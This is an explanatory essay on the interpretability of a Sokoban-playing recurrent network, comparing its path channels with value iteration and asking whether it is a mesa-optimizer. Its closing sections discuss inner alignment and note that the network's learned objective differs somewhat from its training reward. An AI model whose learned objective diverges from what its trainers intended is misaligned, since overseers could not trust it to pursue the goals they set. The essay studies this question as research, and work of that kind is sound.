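| x, right | 0.53 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
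| x, left | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

The signal from the target behaves much like value iteration. It travels at the same speed and weakens with distance, but it loses 40% at each corner instead of 10%. If two routes were equally long, the one with more corners would therefore get a weaker signal. The larger loss at corners has some basis in Sokoban, because the agent has to take at least two extra steps to reach another side of a box before turning it.

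In a value map, action values rise steadily along the route towards the goal, whereas the sums of the two signals fall until the middle and then rise again. An agent that always moved to the neighbour with the highest sum would therefore never leave S. The sums are useful only for comparing directions on the same square, such as down and right on b.

On b, the wrong direction leads at first. After round 3, the box's signal gives 0.81 for going right into the dead end and 0.54 for turning down. In round 4, the target's signal arrives and raises the total for down to 1.03. If the directions competed very quickly, the correct turn could already have been removed by then. In the real network, the encoder's longer reach and the negative signals from walls make this mistake less likely.

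Extending the plan from both ends also takes fewer iterations. Every move on the route has some activation after round 3, while value iteration takes six sweeps to reach S.

At x, value iteration favours going left, back towards the route, but the kernel favours going right, because the box's signal arrived from the left and continues straight. The kernel's mistake doesn't matter as long as the box turns down at b and never reaches x.

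### Why the channels resemble action values

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path channels as "state-action activations" and compare them to a value function, based on several features that also appear in the example. They do not claim that the network performs Bellman backups.

The plan-extension kernels encode the learned part of a transition model. A Bellman backup for "right" uses the fact that the move ends one square to the right, and the box-right kernel carries activity between the starting square and that square.

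Targets add positive activity to a route and obstacles add negative activity, so the route's strength depends on what lies along it. The strongest direction on a square then suppresses the others, much as value iteration selects the move with the highest action value. Other channels can influence the choice by adding or subtracting activity along a route, as small rewards or penalties on particular squares could in value iteration.

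Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the network with search programs in general. They list four parts that such a program needs:

- a representation of states
- a transition model
- a heuristic, which decides what to explore next
- a value function, which decides between the resulting plans

A\*, for example, explores positions in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and chooses between finished plans by their actual length. The Sokoban network makes that final choice by the strength of its path channels instead.

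The channels thus store the plan and its value in the same numbers, so weakening a route's score also erases the route. A conventional program can store the two separately and change the score without changing the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's effective value as the result of an equilibrium, because it depends on how activity spreads and balances along the whole route.

The network also holds several copies of this map, whereas value iteration keeps only one table. Each of the three layers has its own path channels, and so its own version of the plan and its valuation.

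Negative signals fit the comparison less well than positive ones. Suppose a move leads to a square with two onward moves, one worth 1 and the other worth −1. A Bellman backup takes the maximum and ignores the bad move. A kernel that adds both with equal weights gets 0, because the bad move cancels the good one. The real network has to offset these negative signals with stronger positive activity, and it probably does this wherever a route turns at a wall.

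In the small maze, value iteration gives the dead end at z a value of 0.53, because an agent there can still walk back and reach the goal. The network would tend to push its activations for a route into that dead end below zero. These activations reflect whether a move belongs in the current plan more than how well the agent could still do after making it.

Taufeeque and colleagues have become more cautious in their wording. The title of the earlier version refers to a "transition model and value function", while the published title mentions only path channels and plan-extension kernels. In their conference slides, they call what they found "sort of a value function".

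### Signals that start from the box

Value iteration has no counterpart to the signal that starts from the box. An action value measures what can happen after a move, so it doesn't depend on how the box got to its current square. If the box in the small maze started on d instead of S, all the action values would stay the same, but the signal from the box would change completely because it shows which squares the box might reach.

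A route becomes strong at squares where both signals are present, meaning that the box can reach the square and continue from it to a target. Value iteration handles these two conditions separately. It first computes values for every square, including those the box will never visit, and then follows the best moves from the start.

Bush and colleagues suggest that this two-way growth may help explain why the Sokoban agent can compete with specialised planning networks that search only forward. An ordinary program that searches from both ends has fewer squares to examine. On an open grid, 85 squares lie within six moves of a starting point, but only 25 lie within three, so two searches that meet halfway examine about 50. A convolution updates all squares at once, so the Sokoban network gains mainly by needing fewer ticks.

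The direction of growth is easy to miss because a finished route looks the same whichever end it started from. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained box-pushing network and asked them whether it forms internal plans. They withheld the findings of a paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, and turned off internet access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings, but not the two-way planning. They were better at finding what the network represents than at explaining how it builds a plan.

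This failure doesn't cast doubt on the original finding, because the kernels run in both directions. But it shows that researchers can miss the most important difference from value iteration even when the plan is easy to read.

### Does a route's strength depend on its length?

Training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step. If two routes lead to the same result but one takes six more steps, a correct value function without discounting must rate the longer route 0.6 lower. Taufeeque and colleagues write, however, that the values in the path channels "do not capture plan length at all". They attribute the network's preference for short routes to the kernels, since a shorter route usually connects first.

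Their evidence is the level in which they gave two routes a head start and the network chose the one with 13 squares over the one with seven. Value iteration would eventually correct such a head start. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the last push, the first push is worth 0.53 on the seven-square route and 0.28 on the 13-square route. If the longer route's starting values were too high by 1, the error would shrink by at least a tenth per sweep. After 14 sweeps it would be smaller than the difference between these two values, and the shorter route would have the higher value.

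In the Sokoban network, competition between directions can make the early lead permanent.

Yet activity also fades with distance, which seems to contradict the claim that the network doesn't encode length. If a signal keeps 80% of its strength with each move, its strength shows how far it has traveled, just as a value with a discount of 0.8 would. On large boards, this fading prevents the network from connecting distant boxes and targets.

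The two findings are compatible if fading matters mainly while a route is growing. Once a route has connected, its squares support one another from both sides, and the gate functions shrink any remaining differences. For example, $\tanh$ maps 2 to 0.96 and 4 to 0.999. Two finished routes could end up almost equally strong, even if one is much longer and took more time to connect.

On this reading, length affects whether and when a route connects but has little effect on its strength afterwards, so "at all" is too strong, at least for distances beyond 10 to 15 squares. One could test this by measuring the activation on the box's square for finished routes that vary widely in length but have the same number of corners.

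Fading also does more harm in the network than discounting does in value iteration. With a discount of 0.8, the first move of a 40-move route has a value of about 0.00017, and the first move of a 42-move route about 0.00011. A program can still choose the shorter route because only the order of the values matters. In the network, activity this weak would be too small relative to the gates' other inputs to have an effect.

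Route length affects the network's estimate of future reward, which the network probably computes by counting the active squares in the path channels. A count over the whole map can capture the penalty for each step even if no single activation does. But the network can't use this estimate to choose between routes as they grow, because the final layers that produce it don't feed back into the recurrent layers.

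### One map for millions of arrangements

In a maze, one number per square can be a complete value function, because only the agent's square changes. In Sokoban, the value of a position depends on where the agent and all four boxes are, and they can be arranged in about 38 million ways on an 8×8 floor without inner walls. On the same floor, the network's 96 output channels hold only 96 × 64 = 6,144 numbers. Inner walls reduce the number of arrangements, but a level with just 30 open squares still has 712,530, far too many for the channels to hold a number for each.

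The storage argument alone is not conclusive, because a network could compute each value when it needs it instead of storing them all. A more serious problem is that one square and one direction don't identify a state. To push a box right from a square in the middle of the board, the agent has to stand on the box's left, which leaves 62 squares for the other three boxes and 37,820 ways to arrange them. A true action-value function can assign the push a different value for each arrangement, but a path channel has one number for all of them.

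Bush and colleagues' corridor levels show why these differences matter. Pushing the nearby box onto its target loses the level if another box still has to pass through the corridor, but is harmless once that box has passed.

The network can account for the current positions of the other boxes because it updates the map after every move. But a Bellman backup for Sokoban would also need separate values for the arrangements that could arise after each push, and a single map can't hold them all at once.

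The kernel example has the same limitation. The kernel found a complete route from S to G, but in a real game the agent couldn't make the first push because there is a wall behind the box. The true value of this position consists only of penalties for wasted steps. The real network would be more likely to detect this problem because it also plans the agent's path, and Bush and colleagues saw it replace a route when the agent couldn't reach the side of a box it needed to push from.

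Path channels are therefore closer to the action values of a simpler game, in which each box moves separately and the agent can reach any side of it. The rest of the network adjusts these separate routes so that they fit together. Competition between directions removes some conflicts, and the long-term channels hold a later push until an earlier one is over.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

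Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this term for a learned system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it carries out a search of its own. The base optimizer is the training process, which searches for weights that score well.

The term matters in AI safety because the objective of that inner search may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the problem of making the two objectives match.

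Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap, for example, is good at keeping water in a bottle, but the optimizer is the person who searched for a suitable design. The definition includes planning algorithms, so if the Sokoban network plans, it may be an optimizer too.

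The network partly meets the search requirement. It can keep two routes for a box active at once, strengthen one and remove the other, and it can abandon a route that runs into a wall. However, these are routes for single boxes, and nobody has shown that the network forms several complete plans for a level and compares them. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search explicitly.

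The requirement for an explicit objective is harder to meet. The target channels mark where boxes should go, and the activity that spreads from them favours routes that end there. Together they represent a goal, but they aren't a function that takes a plan and returns a score. The strength of a route comes closest to such a score, but it also depends on when the route connected and on small differences between the weights for different directions.

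In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk given while the group was still trying to reproduce the Sokoban agent, Garriga-Alonso hypothesized that a network holds candidate plans and evaluations of how good they are, and hoped to detect both with probes. The group did find plans, but the evaluations were less explicit than the researchers had expected, because they were part of the same activations as the plans.

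In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. They define optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. This definition doesn't require an explicit objective, so the network fits it better. The fit is still imperfect because the network sometimes picks whichever route had the better start.

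FAR AI, the group behind this work, had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post announcing the 2024 results. The evidence was then mainly behavioural, such as the benefit of thinking steps. One reader asked how the researchers knew that the network used the extra time to search, rather than to compute more complex features of the board as an ordinary network with more layers might. The reader also pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires internal search.

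The later work on weights answers much of this question, since it shows that extra ticks extend, compare and remove routes. But the two descriptions are compatible, because each extension is also a convolution that computes a feature of a square: whether a box will move from there. An ordinary deep network without memory can also produce a readable Sokoban plan, so a deeper stack of features can do at least some of the same work.

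Another reader doubted that the network would behave as a utility maximizer, a system that always chooses the outcome it ranks highest. The head-start experiment somewhat supports this doubt, because a utility maximizer would rank the same two routes the same way no matter which had grown further at the start. In the same discussion, a co-author of the post called the network "a really good mesa-optimizer candidate" and added that it remained to be seen how good.

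The researcher who drew DT-Net's provisional answers in 2023 considered the maze network technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two ends in a loop-free maze. But the researcher thought the range of goals it can pursue was too limited to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Under the stricter definition, the network may not be an optimizer at all, since dead-end filling removes squares without comparing or scoring paths.

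The Sokoban network is a better candidate because it has to choose between routes, and its choices affect what it can do later. It also copes with new layouts and extra boxes. But its goal is always to get boxes onto targets, and no experiment described so far has given it a different one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the network's inner objective with its training reward. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but the strength of a finished route apparently doesn't include one. They consider this mismatch benign because shorter routes usually connect first and the agent still tends to take them. The objective and the reward favor different routes only in unusual conditions, such as when researchers give a longer route a head start.

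Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is most defensible if the term only requires a learned system that develops and selects plans for a goal, and much less so if the system must score complete plans against an explicit objective. Even under the looser definition, the network provides little evidence about the dangers usually associated with mesa-optimizers. Those dangers depend on systems that plan for consequences in the wider world, and this network plans only where boxes and an agent will move on a grid.
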